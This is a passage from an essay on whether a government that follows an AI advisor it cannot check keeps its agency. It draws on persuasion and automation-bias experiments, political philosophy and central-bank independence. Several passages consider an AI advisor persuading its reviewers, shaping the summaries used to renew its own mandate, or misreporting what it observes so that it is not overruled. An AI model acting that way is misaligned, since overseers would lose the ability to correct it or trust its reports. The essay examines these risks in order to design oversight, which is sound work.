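A human reviewer's agreement with an advisor's recommendation is further evidence for it only if she would have been less likely to agree with a bad one. We can use the puzzle experiments to estimate how strong that evidence is. Suppose half of an advisor's answers are wrong, so that an answer has a 50 per cent chance of being right before anyone reviews it. The last column below shows the chance that it is right once we learn that a person who consulted the advisor followed it. In the first row, for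 example, this is 92.7 / (92.7 + 79.8), or 54 per cent.

| Shaw and Nave's experiments | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Chance that an answer someone followed was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 92.7% | 79.8% | 54% |
| Second, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 52% |
| Second, 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% | 48% |
| Third, no rewards or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 52% |
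| Third, rewards and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 62% |

In most of these conditions, a person's agreement with the AI was almost no evidence that its advice was right. Under time pressure it was no evidence at all, and the dip below 50 per cent is probably noise. Even with rewards and feedback, agreement was only modest evidence.

ChatGPT's explanations in those experiments were short. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems whose task was to change people's minds. Participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with an AI system or a human, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the positions, done about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. They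 moved people 8.3 points further than an unrelated chat did, and the AI systems moved people another 4.6 points. Of the people who initially opposed a position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group of human persuaders.

The debaters had picked these positions because they expected to argue them persuasively, which doesn't mean they had good grounds to think them true. A shift towards such a position is therefore better evidence of the advocate's skill than of the policy's merit. An advisor this persuasive could get a reviewer to agree with many of its recommendations, and her agreement would then be partly a result of its persuasion.

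The AI systems' advantage seems to come from producing more information faster. They replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held an AI system to roughly human length and speed, it only tied with the debaters, who by then had practised against the AI that had beaten them. A government could impose the same limits on AI advisors. This would remove their advantage over a skilled human advocate but still leave them with plenty of influence, since the coached debaters moved people by nearly ten points.

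Someone who changes her mind on an advisor's word may be responding sensibly to accurate information she didn't have before. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a persuasive chatbot whose claims scored above the researchers' accuracy threshold 95.7 per cent of the time. But an advisor can mislead people with true statements by choosing which ones to include. The same researchers found that disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade made it less persuasive, but such a warning doesn't tell people what the chatbot left out. A reviewer would provide a more independent check if she examined the evidence and wrote down her own conclusion before seeing the advisor's.

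### What people want to keep for themselves

People don't always look for an advisor that agrees with them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 people in the United States and Britain a questionnaire about their values, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three AI advisors. Suppose someone who puts her family first is deciding whether to take a promotion. One advisor tells her to turn it down because her children need her. Another also tells her to turn it down, but so that she stays free for a bigger offer. The third tells her to take it because the money will help her care for her children.

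Participants chose the third kind of advisor, which shared their values but recommended the opposite choice, 40 per cent of the time. They chose the advisor that matched both their values and their decision 31 per cent of the time, and the one that matched only their decision 29 per cent. This may not show that people want an advisor to challenge them on their own terms, because the researchers inferred each person's preferred decision from the questionnaire, and some of those who chose the third advisor may have wanted the promotion all along. The study also measured only whom people would ask, not whether they would follow the advice.

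Park and colleagues then offered people the same three advisors for new, hypothetical tasks and let them choose none. People declined all three 12 per cent of the time when they would only consult the advisor, 27 per cent when it would draft a message for them to review, and 38 per cent when it would act on their behalf. Wheeler and colleagues similarly found, in a survey of 289 American adults, that many were happy for AI to do much of a task as long as humans stayed involved, supervised it or had the final say.

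Both studies suggest that people think the most important limit is that AI may advise but not act. The puzzle experiments cast doubt on how much that limit protects people, because participants had the final say on every answer and still followed most of the bad advice they received.

Asking people what they would do is also a poor substitute for watching them decide. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, point out that most research on people who consult AI about matters such as health, law or money measures intentions, willingness or reported use, and that researchers seldom observe how far people rely on AI in decisions that matter. The experiments above do observe behaviour, but mostly that of laypeople with little at stake, and the consultants were advising a fictional company.

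Ministers or military officers might catch more bad advice than the participants in these studies, or less. Officials have expert staff and strong reasons to be careful, and in the third puzzle experiment, people who stood to earn money and got immediate feedback caught more of the bad advice. The experiment can't show whether the money or the feedback helped. A head of government has strong motivation but may not get clear feedback. If she disperses the aircraft and no attack comes, she may never find out whether the advisor was wrong or the dispersal worked.

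## How a delegation endorsed in advance can express agency

According to premise 4 of the trap argument, people who do what an uncheckable analysis implies are not exercising agency. Experiments can show how often people follow bad advice, but not whether someone who follows advice has stopped deciding for herself. That depends on what deciding for oneself requires, which philosophers have debated mostly with governments and doctors in mind.

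### Taking another's word

Wolff (1970) makes the best case for the premise in *The Conflict Between Authority and Autonomy*, an extract from his book *In Defense of Anarchism*, although his target was the state. He argues that because people can reason about their choices, they have a duty to take responsibility for them. Taking responsibility involves finding out the facts, predicting outcomes, and examining one's motives and principles. In his view, an autonomous person may do what someone else tells her to, but never because he told her to. If he offers advice, she has to judge for herself whether it is good.

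Wolff thinks an autonomous person learns about her moral obligations from others only in the way a mathematician learns from a colleague's proof, which she can see is valid even though she would never have thought of it. He contrasts this with accepting an explorer's account of places one cannot see. The head of government in the border crisis relies on her advisor in this second way, because she cannot retrace the advisor's analysis.

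But his comparison is about moral obligations, and a troop movement is a matter of fact. On a narrow reading, Wolff would let her accept the 70 per cent figure as she would accept a map, provided she decided for herself what to do about it. She could not accept the recommendation to close the strait that way. This reading is hard to defend because Wolff also expects a responsible person to gain knowledge and predict outcomes, and because, as Rudner argued, forecasts involve value judgments too.

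Wolff thinks it can be reasonable to defer. He calls it reasonable for a patient to let his doctor decide his treatment, and wonders whether, "in a complex world of technical expertise", it is ever reasonable to do otherwise. The patient forfeits his autonomy over his health but not over his legal affairs. People can also forfeit their autonomy for a limited time, or with exceptions, such as a refusal to kill. Wolff adds that they remain responsible for what they do. On this view, the head of government gives up her autonomy for a night, perhaps sensibly, and is still responsible for the order.

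Another of Wolff's examples raises a problem for premise 4. A passenger on a sinking ship follows the captain's orders about the lifeboats because everyone else is following them and disobedience would cause confusion. Wolff thinks this passenger keeps his autonomy, since he would do the same if everyone were following another passenger's orders. The passenger has his own reason for complying, but the patient may have one too, since the doctor has trained for years and is usually right. Wolff could reply that the passenger has judged the action, whereas the patient has judged only the doctor. Much of the dispute over premise 4 is about whether judging a source can replace judging its advice.

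### Deferring for one's own reasons

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that a delegation endorsed in advance can often express agency. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asks what could justify subjecting one's will to someone else's. His answer, the normal justification thesis, is that an authority's directives have a claim on a person if following them, rather than her own judgment, would help her act better on the reasons that already apply to her. In *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*, Gur (2024) examines this answer as a reply to Wolff.

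Suppose the head of government has good reason to avoid a war and good reason to protect her air force. She has three hours to decide whether to disperse the aircraft or leave them where they are. In ten such crises, she would choose correctly in six, and the advisor would choose correctly in eight. By following the advisor, she would more often do what her existing reasons support. Raz also thinks a directive should replace her own judgment on the matter, which seems to be what Wolff objects to. But if she follows the advisor only when she already agrees with it, she will still choose correctly in only six.

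Raz adds the condition that getting the answer right must matter more than deciding for oneself. Most people would rather choose their own spouse, even if a matchmaker might choose better. Being right seems to matter more for decisions about moving aircraft. But perhaps a people should decide for itself whether to go to war, even if it decides less well.

The thesis shows when deferring is reasonable, but not whether it expresses agency. An advisor could satisfy it for a person who had never agreed to rely on the advisor or given it a goal. A person also may not accept the reasons that apply to her. An advisor that understood the national interest better than the head of government might satisfy the thesis while ignoring her ranking of peace above the strait. She would then get good decisions that did not depend on her goals.

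Gerald Dworkin's *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988) ties deference more closely to the person who defers by treating autonomy as a capacity to reflect on one's desires and to accept them or try to change them in light of preferences about what to want. Stanford Humanities Center's *Preferences among Preferences* describes a smoker who wants to smoke but also wants not to want it. If she asks her husband to hide the cigarettes, she is less free to smoke tonight, but she is living more as she thinks she should. Similarly, a head of government who knows that fear makes her reckless might decide, while things are calm, to rely more on an analysis than on her own reactions in a crisis.

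Dworkin accepted an awkward consequence of this view, that a person who wants, on reflection, to be someone who acts at the command of others can be autonomous in obeying them. If so, premise 4 is false, but hardly anyone could lose autonomy by consent. The view is therefore a poor guide to the difference between delegation and abdication, because a contented servant who has thought about his position would count as autonomous.

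### Ropes and plans

Jon Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the best-known study of how an earlier decision can govern a later one, argues that people who expect their will to fail can still get what they want by indirect means. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens' song, which lures sailors to their deaths, and survive. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. The ropes restrict him during the song, but without them he could not both hear it and sail home.

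Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, asks how the shipmates know whether to trust the earlier or the later Ulysses, since both give them orders. The answer is fairly easy in the poem because the earlier Ulysses predicted what the later one would say, and everyone knows the song distorts judgment. A head of government's motives are harder to judge when she wants to overrule her advisor at three in the morning. She may be panicking, or she may have just remembered that a neighbouring country holds military exercises on the border every spring. Under an arrangement that rules out all her second thoughts as panic, she can't use what she knows.

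An AI advisor also differs from the ropes that tied Ulysses to the mast because it makes decisions. Ulysses had already set his course and needed the ropes only to stop him from changing it. A government that binds itself to follow an AI advisor accepts decisions without yet knowing what they will be, because the advisor works out what to do in situations nobody foresaw.

Michael Bratman's account of planning in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) fits delegation more closely. Bratman argues that people need plans because they have little time to deliberate when they act. Most plans are partial. Someone who decides to spend August in Lisbon can stop comparing it with Oslo and choose a flight and hotel later, considering only options that fit the plan. She would be foolish to reconsider Lisbon every morning, or to stick to it after an earthquake had closed the airport.

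Someone or something else can fill in the missing parts. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) give the example of a driverless taxi. A passenger names her destination and leaves the driving to the vehicle, because no one could list every turn and swerve beforehand. Although Chai and Railton warn that she loses some control by doing so, she still decides where she is going.

Now suppose that last year the head of government spent a week with her ministers on a plan for border crises. Their first priority was to avoid a war, and their second was to protect the air force. They decided that the aircraft should disperse, within national airspace, whenever the advisor put the chance of attack above 50 per cent. Tonight the advisor's estimate is between 50 and 80 per cent, so she signs the dispersal order. If they had set the threshold at 80 per cent, the aircraft would have stayed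 where they were. As long as the advisor reports its estimate honestly and the estimate is roughly accurate, she can follow an analysis she cannot check and still have the outcome depend on her goals, which premise 4 denies.

However, the plan includes nothing about the strait. If neither she nor her ministers ever considered closing it, that part of the order follows from no earlier decision. Premise 4 could then be true of the strait even though it is false of the aircraft.

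### The key to the drinks cabinet

A plan gives her little control if the advisor, or whoever runs it, can depart from the plan at will. Philip Pettit has long defended republicanism, the philosophical view that people are free only if nobody has unchecked power over their choices. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) describes a doorkeeper who can shut any door whenever he likes. Even if the doorkeeper never shuts one, people go through only because he lets them, and Pettit calls this standby control. An advisor that has always followed the plan could still have this kind of control.

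Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, recounts an example from Pettit. A man who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to his alcohol cabinet and makes the friend promise not to return it until 24 hours after he asks. One evening he asks for it, and the friend makes him wait. The friend has restricted the man's choice, but on terms the man set himself, so the man remains in control.

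If there were no such agreement and the friend kept the key for 24 hours because the drinker irritated him, the cabinet would stay locked for just as long, but the friend would be in charge. Pettit thinks the same would be true if the friend acted out of kindness, because the drinker would still depend on what the friend happened to want.

The terms work because the delay is long enough for a craving to pass and ends regardless of what the friend thinks. If the friend could keep the key until he judged the drinker ready, the drinker would get it back only if the friend agreed. A government would be in that position if it could stop using an AI advisor only after the advisor had certified that human staff were ready to take over.

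Any delay in overruling the advisor has to be shorter than the time a bad decision takes to become permanent. A day's delay suits someone who loses nothing by waiting for a drink, but it would make the power to overrule useless to the head of government, because by morning the decision could not be reversed. She needs to be able to stop the closure of the strait within minutes, though she could wait months to end the contract with the supplier.

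The promise is the weak point in Pettit's example. He holds that a slave with a well-meaning master is still unfree because the master could change his mind, so any check on the master's power has to come from outside him. But in the example, only the friend's word binds him. By Pettit's standard, the drinker seems to control the arrangement only if he has a spare key or some hold over the friend beyond the promise.

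Simpson argues that the problem is general, because anyone who could protect a person from others could also join with others against her. On this view, nobody can be free in Pettit's sense, and people have to rely on one another's virtue. But in *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) requires only enough protection for people to look others in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, and he thinks social norms or the prospect of ostracism can sometimes provide it. Ostracism would not obviously restrain an AI system, so a government would have to depend more on safeguards such as a separate source of analysis and the technical means to shut the advisor down.

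Pettit also counts misrepresenting an option to someone or keeping it off the agenda as interference, so an advisor could interfere with a decision while obeying every instruction. He adds that an agent can dominate someone only if it knows about its power. Whether an AI system meets that condition is debatable, but the company that trains it clearly does. A government whose advisor always obeys it could still be under the power of a developer that can alter the advisor overnight.

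Pettit and Dworkin disagree about the contented servant. Pettit borrows Isaiah Berlin's argument that a prisoner cannot free himself by learning to like prison. He says a restriction makes someone less free even if he welcomes it, unless it is subject to his own will. If agency means making what happens depend on one's goals, Pettit has the stronger view, because the master can still decide everything however contented the servant is. Likewise, a government that has come to like its AI advisor may have no control over it.

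### Giving up freedom by choice

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that the principle of freedom does not allow a person to sell himself into slavery. We usually leave people's choices alone out of respect for their liberty, and this choice would end the chooser's liberty for good. Mill was discussing whether the law should enforce such a contract. Wolff agrees with Rousseau's related claim that nobody can become a slave even by choice, but only in the sense that slaves remain morally responsible for what they do. He insists that people can put themselves in a position of mindless obedience.

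Wolff is surely right that people can freely choose to become slaves, but that choice doesn't make the master's later decisions their own. Similarly, a government that irrevocably put an AI advisor in charge of its defence would exercise agency in making that choice but have none over its defence afterwards.

The drinker gives up far less, since the arrangement covers one cabinet and he can end it with a day's notice. Both limits help, but how much each protects him depends on what is at stake. Losing the cabinet key forever wouldn't do him much harm, while a friend with control of his bank account could ruin him in an afternoon.

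Some philosophers doubt that an earlier self has any right to bind a later one. Binding Ulysses seems easy to justify because the later Ulysses is under a spell. But suppose the head of government ranked peace above the strait in her first year, and has since concluded, after careful thought, that losing the strait would leave the country short of food. If the advisor still applies the old ranking, it overrides her current judgment with one she has abandoned. Her earlier decision deserves some protection from moods and passing doubts, as Bratman's account suggests, but it is hard to see why it should also be protected from a considered change of mind.

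Telling a mood from a change of mind is hard in practice. The drinker's 24-hour wait works well for this, because a wish that lasts a full day is probably not a craving. A government cannot wait a day in the middle of a crisis, so it has to reconsider the advisor's goals and limits between crises, on dates set in advance.

### Endorsements that the advisor helped to produce

People can also go along with an arrangement they never decided on. *The philosophic turn for AI agents* (Koralus, 2025) discusses employers who enrol their staff in a pension plan by default. Some employees stay in only because they never look at the opt-out form, and it would be odd to say that they endorse the plan. Similarly, a ministry that acquired an AI advisor as part of a larger software contract, and has used it ever since, may never have endorsed its use.

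Koralus is mainly concerned with a dilemma that arises because modern life involves more choices, and harder ones, than people can handle alone. If they refuse AI help, they may become ineffective, especially when competing with others who use it, and may stop believing that they can achieve anything. If they accept it, they risk letting the system's framing and recommendations set their priorities, until they are living by what Koralus calls "autocomplete for life". He describes the first danger as a loss of agency and the second as a loss of autonomy, but both are losses of agency if agency includes setting one's own goals.

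This is close to the trap argument, since competition again pushes people towards reliance. But Koralus thinks AI systems with the right design would let people escape both dangers.

The second danger particularly threatens advance endorsement. Koralus points out that people partly discover what they value by making decisions. If AI systems help with most of those decisions, they may shape the standards by which people judge their options, including the option of no longer using AI. For example, a defence ministry might renew its advisor's mandate every year based on a summary the advisor writes, which reports what is easy to measure, such as how quickly staff responded to alerts. Even if the officials thought seriously about each renewal and nobody lied to them, after five years they could come to think of good defence as quick responses, and judge the advisor excellent by that standard.

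Outside influence shapes every opinion to some extent, so influence alone cannot make an endorsement worthless. Koralus proposes that a changed view is still a person's own if whatever prompted the change helped her towards "erotetic equilibrium", the state in which her judgment would survive an appropriate range of further questions. He imagines a hurried customer on a food delivery app who would normally order fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, and would choose the same after thinking longer. He sees a banner showing the most popular dish in the area and orders that instead for fear of missing out. The banner removed no option and contained nothing false, but his choice wouldn't survive a few questions about what he wants from dinner.

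People don't have to ask themselves every question each time they make a decision. Koralus observes that someone who has stocked his fridge with care, rather than filled it with cake and champagne, can take whatever is in front of him and still eat a meal he would choose on reflection. Endorsing an AI advisor in advance should work the same way for a government. If the ministers have thought hard enough about the advisor's goals and limits, the head of government can sign quickly tonight and reach the decision she would have reached with four days to think.

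The test depends heavily on who chooses the questions. An advisor could raise only questions that its recommendation would survive, and Koralus concedes that a sophist can look like a philosopher. He therefore wants systems that seek the truth themselves and draw their questions from many communities instead of a central authority. This design is still a sketch, and nobody has shown that it works. Officials who cannot check an advisor's analysis would also struggle to check whether the advisor is seeking the truth. It would be better for them to get questions from people who want to find fault with the advisor, such as a rival supplier or the officials who argued against buying it.

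### When the principal is a state

In a state, the people who endorse an advisor may not be the people who later have to follow it, and the consequences may fall on someone else. In a later book, also called *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster retreated from treating constitutions as self-binding because the people who write them are often trying to bind other people. For example, a government that gives an independent central bank control of interest rates binds its successors as well as itself.

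States have something like Bratman's plans. Laws and standing orders remain in force when the people who wrote them leave, and a new head of government inherits the AI advisor's mandate in the same way. If she knows what is in it, could end it, and decides to keep it, it becomes her policy as much as her predecessor's. It remains only her predecessor's policy if nobody has told her about it or if ending it would take longer than her term.

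The crews who fish in the strait had no part in this. On Raz's thesis, a government might have authority over them simply because they do better by following it. But a competent dictator could also make people better off this way. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues against using the thesis to test whether a democratic authority is legitimate.

Pettit, in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, likewise prefers theories that require the state not to dominate its citizens over theories that consider only the state's benefits or merits. In Simpson's account, each citizen should have an equal share of influence over the government, but she can't demand more, because she would then dominate everyone else. So the fishing crews cannot expect a veto over closing the strait, but they can expect a share of control over the people who set the advisor's priorities.

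The voters therefore have to control the government, and the government has to control the advisor. A government could set good terms for its advisor but hide them from the voters, who would then have no say in them. It might have a good reason to hide them, since publishing the threshold at which the aircraft disperse would help the neighbour. A legislature can ask a small committee to read the secret parts, but this gives most voters only very indirect control. Philosophers' accounts of how people bind themselves can still apply to a state, but a state's endorsement can fail in ways that a person's cannot.

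### What an endorsement needs in order to count

Premise 4 is false as a general claim. A person who follows an analysis she cannot check may be carrying out her own decision, but only if she knew what she was endorsing, formed her view of the advisor independently of it, and can still stop relying on it.

She needs to know about the advisor more than about each analysis. She should know which decisions the arrangement covers, whose goals the advisor applies, and how often and in what circumstances it is wrong. A patient can know this much about a doctor, but it is much harder to know about an advisor on border crises, because success in invented crises may not carry over to real ones.

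An endorsement is independent only if it rests on evidence that neither the advisor nor its developer selected. The ministry that received annual summaries could have protected itself by writing down what it meant by good defence before the first summary arrived, and by having someone independent of both measure the results. Without these steps, its approval mostly reflects the advisor's influence.

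A government must be able to reverse a delegation in practice as well as in law. It may keep the legal right to drop its advisor long after its last experienced analysts have retired, but that right is of little use if nobody is left who can do the work. The government can test how well it would manage without the advisor by switching it off for a week while the border is quiet.

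## Central banks: a set goal and a power to overrule

In most rich democracies a central bank sets short-term interest rates, a job that finance ministers used to do in many countries. Economists tend to justify this arrangement by arguing that a government that controls interest rates is always tempted to break its promises about inflation. Because everyone knows this, the government does worse, by its own standards, than if it had given control away. Central bankers also usually know more about the economy than ministers do, but that isn't the reason economists tend to give.

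### A promise that nobody believes

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, called this problem time inconsistency. A policy is time-inconsistent if it is the best one to announce but is no longer the best one to carry out once people have acted on the announcement. For example, a government might say it will never build defences for houses on a flood plain. People who believe it will build elsewhere, but if people doubt it and build there anyway, the government will want to protect them, so they were right to doubt it.

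Barro and Gordon worked out what this means for inflation in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model* (1983). Suppose unemployment is 5 per cent when inflation is what people expected. Each point of unexpected inflation lowers unemployment by a point, because employers and workers have already agreed on wages and higher prices make those wages cheaper to pay. The government wants zero inflation and 3 per cent unemployment. Its loss is the square of inflation plus the square of the gap between unemployment and 3 per cent.

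If the government promises zero inflation, and people believe it, keeping the promise gives a loss of 0 + 2² = 4. But once wages are fixed, the government can do better by letting inflation rise to 1 per cent. Unemployment falls to 4 per cent and the loss falls to 1² + 1² = 2. Workers anticipate this and ask for higher wages to match 1 per cent inflation. The government then prefers 1.5 per cent, and so on. The process stops at 2 per cent, where a further surprise would add more to the loss through higher inflation than it would remove through lower unemployment. Unemployment is back at 5 per cent and the loss is 2² + 2² = 8, twice what it would have been if the government had been unable to break its promise.

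Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed giving the decision to someone who dislikes inflation more than the government does. If the banker gives inflation four times as much weight as the government does, inflation is 0.5 per cent instead of 2. Unemployment stays at 5 per cent, so the lower inflation reduces the government's loss, to 4.25. The government gets more of what it wants by delegating to a banker with different preferences than by deciding for itself.

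A banker who cared only about inflation would reduce the loss to 4 in ordinary years, but Rogoff advised against appointing one. Suppose a financial crisis adds 5 points to unemployment after employers and workers have agreed on wages. The government would accept 3.75 per cent inflation to hold unemployment to 6.75 per cent. Rogoff's banker would accept only 1.5 per cent inflation, which would leave unemployment at 9 per cent, and a banker who cared only about inflation would do even less to reduce unemployment.

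Alesina and Summers (1993) found that among 16 developed countries, those with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no clear difference in growth or unemployment. This fits the theory, but Adam Posen, an economist, objected that countries where powerful groups oppose inflation may end up with both low inflation and an independent bank. Alan Blinder, a former vice chair of the US Federal Reserve, wrote that he never encountered the temptation to create surprise inflation there, though his experience is better evidence about central bankers than about finance ministers facing an election.

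### An override that nobody uses

In *Two Fallacies Concerning Central-Bank Independence* (1995), Bennett McCallum argued that delegation only moves the problem, because a government tempted to break a promise about inflation should be just as tempted to overrule the bank. Lohmann had already proposed a solution in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992). In her model, the government can overrule the bank whenever it likes but incurs a penalty for doing so.

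Suppose overruling Rogoff's banker adds 4.5 to the government's loss. In an ordinary year, taking over would reduce that loss by only about 1.1, so the government leaves the bank alone. After the financial crisis, taking over would reduce it by about 10.1, so the government would overrule a bank that stuck to 1.5 per cent inflation. The bank anticipates this and raises inflation to 2.25 per cent, just enough that the government no longer benefits from overruling it.

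| Points the shock adds to unemployment | Inflation the government would choose | Inflation if nobody can overrule the bank | Inflation if overruling the bank costs 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 2.5 | 2.5% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 3.75% | 1.5% | 2.25% |

The table assumes that people expect 0.5 per cent inflation, which is roughly right if large shocks are rare. The bank follows its own rule for shocks of up to 2.5 points and gives way to the government after larger ones.

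The government never overrules the bank in any of these cases, so a count of overrides would be zero whether or not the government had a usable power to overrule. Yet after the largest shock, a bank that could be overruled makes a different decision from one that couldn't. A low override rate therefore doesn't prove either that a principal has abdicated or that she is in control. Aghion and Tirole gave a similar warning about subordinates who propose only what their boss will accept, but Lohmann's bank does exactly as it likes most of the time, and the government influences it only in the rare cases that matter most to the government.

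In the model, overruling a delegate can also be too easy. If the government could overrule the bank without any difficulty, the bank would have to do what the government wanted every time, and inflation would go back to 2 per cent. If overruling were so hard that the government could never do it, the government would have to live with 9 per cent unemployment after the crisis. So difficulty in overruling a delegate is no sign that a principal has lost agency, provided she chose that difficulty for a reason and can still overrule the delegate when a great deal is at stake.

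This depends on the government seeing the shock for itself. If only the bank could observe unemployment, it could report that nothing much had happened and keep following its own rule. The head of government in the border crisis is in nearly the same position as a government that can't observe unemployment, because almost everything she knows about the troop movements comes from the advisor she might want to overrule. The bank also gives way because it would rather adjust its policy than be overruled. An AI advisor that didn't care about being overruled would have no such reason to adjust.

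### Who sets the goal and who has the last word

Debelle and Fischer (1994) distinguished goal independence, a central bank's freedom to choose its goal, from instrument independence, its freedom to choose how to pursue that goal. The Bank of England has only instrument independence. The Treasury sets an inflation target of 2 per cent, and a committee at the bank sets the interest rate. If inflation misses the target by more than a percentage point, the governor has to write a public letter explaining why. The US Congress gave the Federal Reserve broader goals (maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates), and the Fed itself decided that stable prices meant 2 per cent inflation. In Canada the government and the central bank agree on the target and review it every five years.

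Canada and Australia also have override clauses. Canada's followed a public row in which the government tried to force out James Coyne, the governor of the Bank of Canada, who resigned in 1961. His successor, Louis Rasminsky, accepted that the government should have the final say, but said that a governor who couldn't carry out its policy in good conscience ought to resign. Since 1967 the finance minister has been able to give the bank a written directive, after consulting the governor and with the cabinet's approval, though no minister has ever done so. The directive has to name a specific policy and the period it covers, and the minister has to publish it.

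In Australia the treasurer and the bank must first try to agree. If they fail, the treasurer can ask the governor-general for an order that sets the bank's policy. The government must then accept responsibility for the policy and give Parliament the order, along with its own reasons and the bank's. No treasurer has used this power. In 2023 an independent review recommended that Parliament repeal it, but Parliament kept it in the reform that followed.

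In both countries, publicity makes it politically harder to overrule the bank. A minister who wanted cheap credit before an election would have to say so in print, alongside the bank's objections, whereas a minister dealing with a collapsing economy might be glad to explain the decision publicly. The deterrent in Lohmann's model works in roughly this way. But the fact that the clauses have never been used can't show that they have influenced the banks. The banks may have given way when it mattered, or they may never have disagreed badly enough with a government.

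In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, offers principles for when a legislature may hand power to an independent agency. Legislators should be able to state the goal clearly, and public support for it should be stable. The goal should be one that politicians have trouble sticking to by themselves. The agency's tools should be known to work, and it shouldn't make major choices about society's values or about who gains and who loses. Legislators also have to be able to monitor the agency, and to say in advance what happens when an emergency takes it to the limits of its powers.

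Critics doubt that central banks pass this test, since higher interest rates benefit savers and cause some borrowers to lose their homes. Still, a bank with a fixed inflation target has less room to choose who benefits than one that sets its own goal. An AI advisor on war and peace would do much worse. It would have to weigh a closed strait against a lost squadron, or the interests of fishing crews against those of pilots, and nobody could be confident that its tools worked.

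Tucker doesn't think a need for expertise is enough to justify independence, because ministers can take expert advice and still make the decision. That is a sensible alternative for interest rates. But according to the trap argument, a minister who takes advice she can't check has given up the decision anyway. If that is right, a government that uses AI systems only as advisors avoids the formal delegation that worries Tucker but still loses control, so it needs to think about goals, limits and monitoring for its advisors too.

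### The attempt to remove a Federal Reserve governor

The Federal Reserve has no override clause like Canada's or Australia's. A president who dislikes its interest rates can complain, or wait to appoint new members to its seven-person Board of Governors, who serve staggered 14-year terms. He can remove a governor only "for cause". No president tried to remove one until August 2025, when Trump wrote to Governor Lisa Cook that he was removing her because she might have made false statements on mortgage agreements.

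Cook denies the charge, which concerns mortgages she took out before she joined the board. In a statement quoted in Khaleej Times' *US Supreme Court rejects Trump's unprecedented bid to fire Fed's Cook* (2026), she called it a pretext and said Trump had tried to fire her because she refused to let political pressure influence interest rates.

In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that Cook could stay in office while her lawsuit continued. The majority ruled on narrow grounds, finding that the president had to tell her what the evidence was and give her a chance to respond. They didn't decide whether the allegations, if true, would justify removing her, but said the threshold for removal had to be substantial.

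The president tried again to remove Cook, and on 5 August 2026 the White House wrote to her lawyer, giving her 21 days to answer the allegations, Mena and English reported for CNN. In October the president formed a three-member committee to recommend whether there was cause to remove her, and the committee scheduled a closed hearing for 14 December, according to Ballard Spahr's *Trump Committee To Hold Hearing On Possible Removal Of Lisa D. Cook* (2026). Raw Story's *Trump sics 'committee of inquiry' on Lisa Cook* (2026) reported that both sides asked a judge on 6 November to put the lawsuit on hold.

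On 17 November Cook's lawyers released a letter saying she would not take part in the White House hearing. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal Reserve’s Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026), they called the committee a façade for a decision the White House had already made. The committee's members include the president's top economic adviser. Officials have threatened to hold the hearing without her. Almost fifteen months after the first attempt to fire her, Cook was still a governor, and no court had ruled on whether the mortgage allegations were true.

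In the United States, Congress delegated control of interest rates and can take it back through legislation. The majority said that Congress could let presidents remove governors at will. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) also lists smaller changes that Congress could make, such as naming the specific causes that justify removal. The dispute is about whether a president can get much the same result without asking Congress.

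There is a democratic case for letting him. On the same day, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court held that the president must be able to remove officers who exercise his power, so that they stay accountable to someone the voters chose. It struck down job protections at the Federal Trade Commission for that reason. The justices made an exception for the Fed, and the majority in Cook's case based it on the history of American central banks. The Congressional Research Service notes that Justice Barrett saw serious tension between the two rulings.

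A threat to remove governors can also influence the Fed even if no one carries it out. The Supreme Court majority pointed out that if any past misstep could serve as a pretext for removal, a governor would have that in mind when she voted. This resembles Lohmann's unused override, but without the publicity that deters governments from using the Canadian and Australian versions. A president could get lower interest rates this way while denying that he had asked for them, and voters wouldn't know whom to blame if inflation rose.

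Trump's attempt to fire the Fed's Cook has already done some harm. Long-dated US government bonds lost value the day after the first attempt, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Moves to Fire Fed’s Cook, Setting Up Legal Fight*, though one day's trading is weak evidence. Some court watchers cited in Courthouse News' *With Fed independence on the line, Supreme Court left no room* thought the justices had released both rulings together to spare investors half an hour of uncertainty about the Fed.

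The president also met political resistance. The Justice Department opened a criminal investigation of Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, over the cost of renovating the Fed's buildings. WDIY's *Supreme Court says Fed's Lisa Cook can stay in her job* (2026) reports that the department dropped the case after a Republican senator threatened to block the president's choice of successor. Powell then apparently decided to stay on the board as an ordinary governor, which denied the president a seat to fill.

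Americans have revoked this kind of delegation before. The charters of the first two national banks had expiry dates, so Congress had to decide whether to renew them. It let the first lapse in 1811 and created another bank five years later. President Jackson vetoed the second bank's renewal in 1832. The majority in the Supreme Court blamed his campaign for much of the financial trouble that followed, including the panics of 1837 and 1907. Economic historians are less sure, and Peter Temin argued in *The Jacksonian Economy* (1969) that the panic of 1837 had mostly foreign causes. Still, the voters who backed Jackson clearly got what they asked for, and the country then went about eighty years before it had another central bank.

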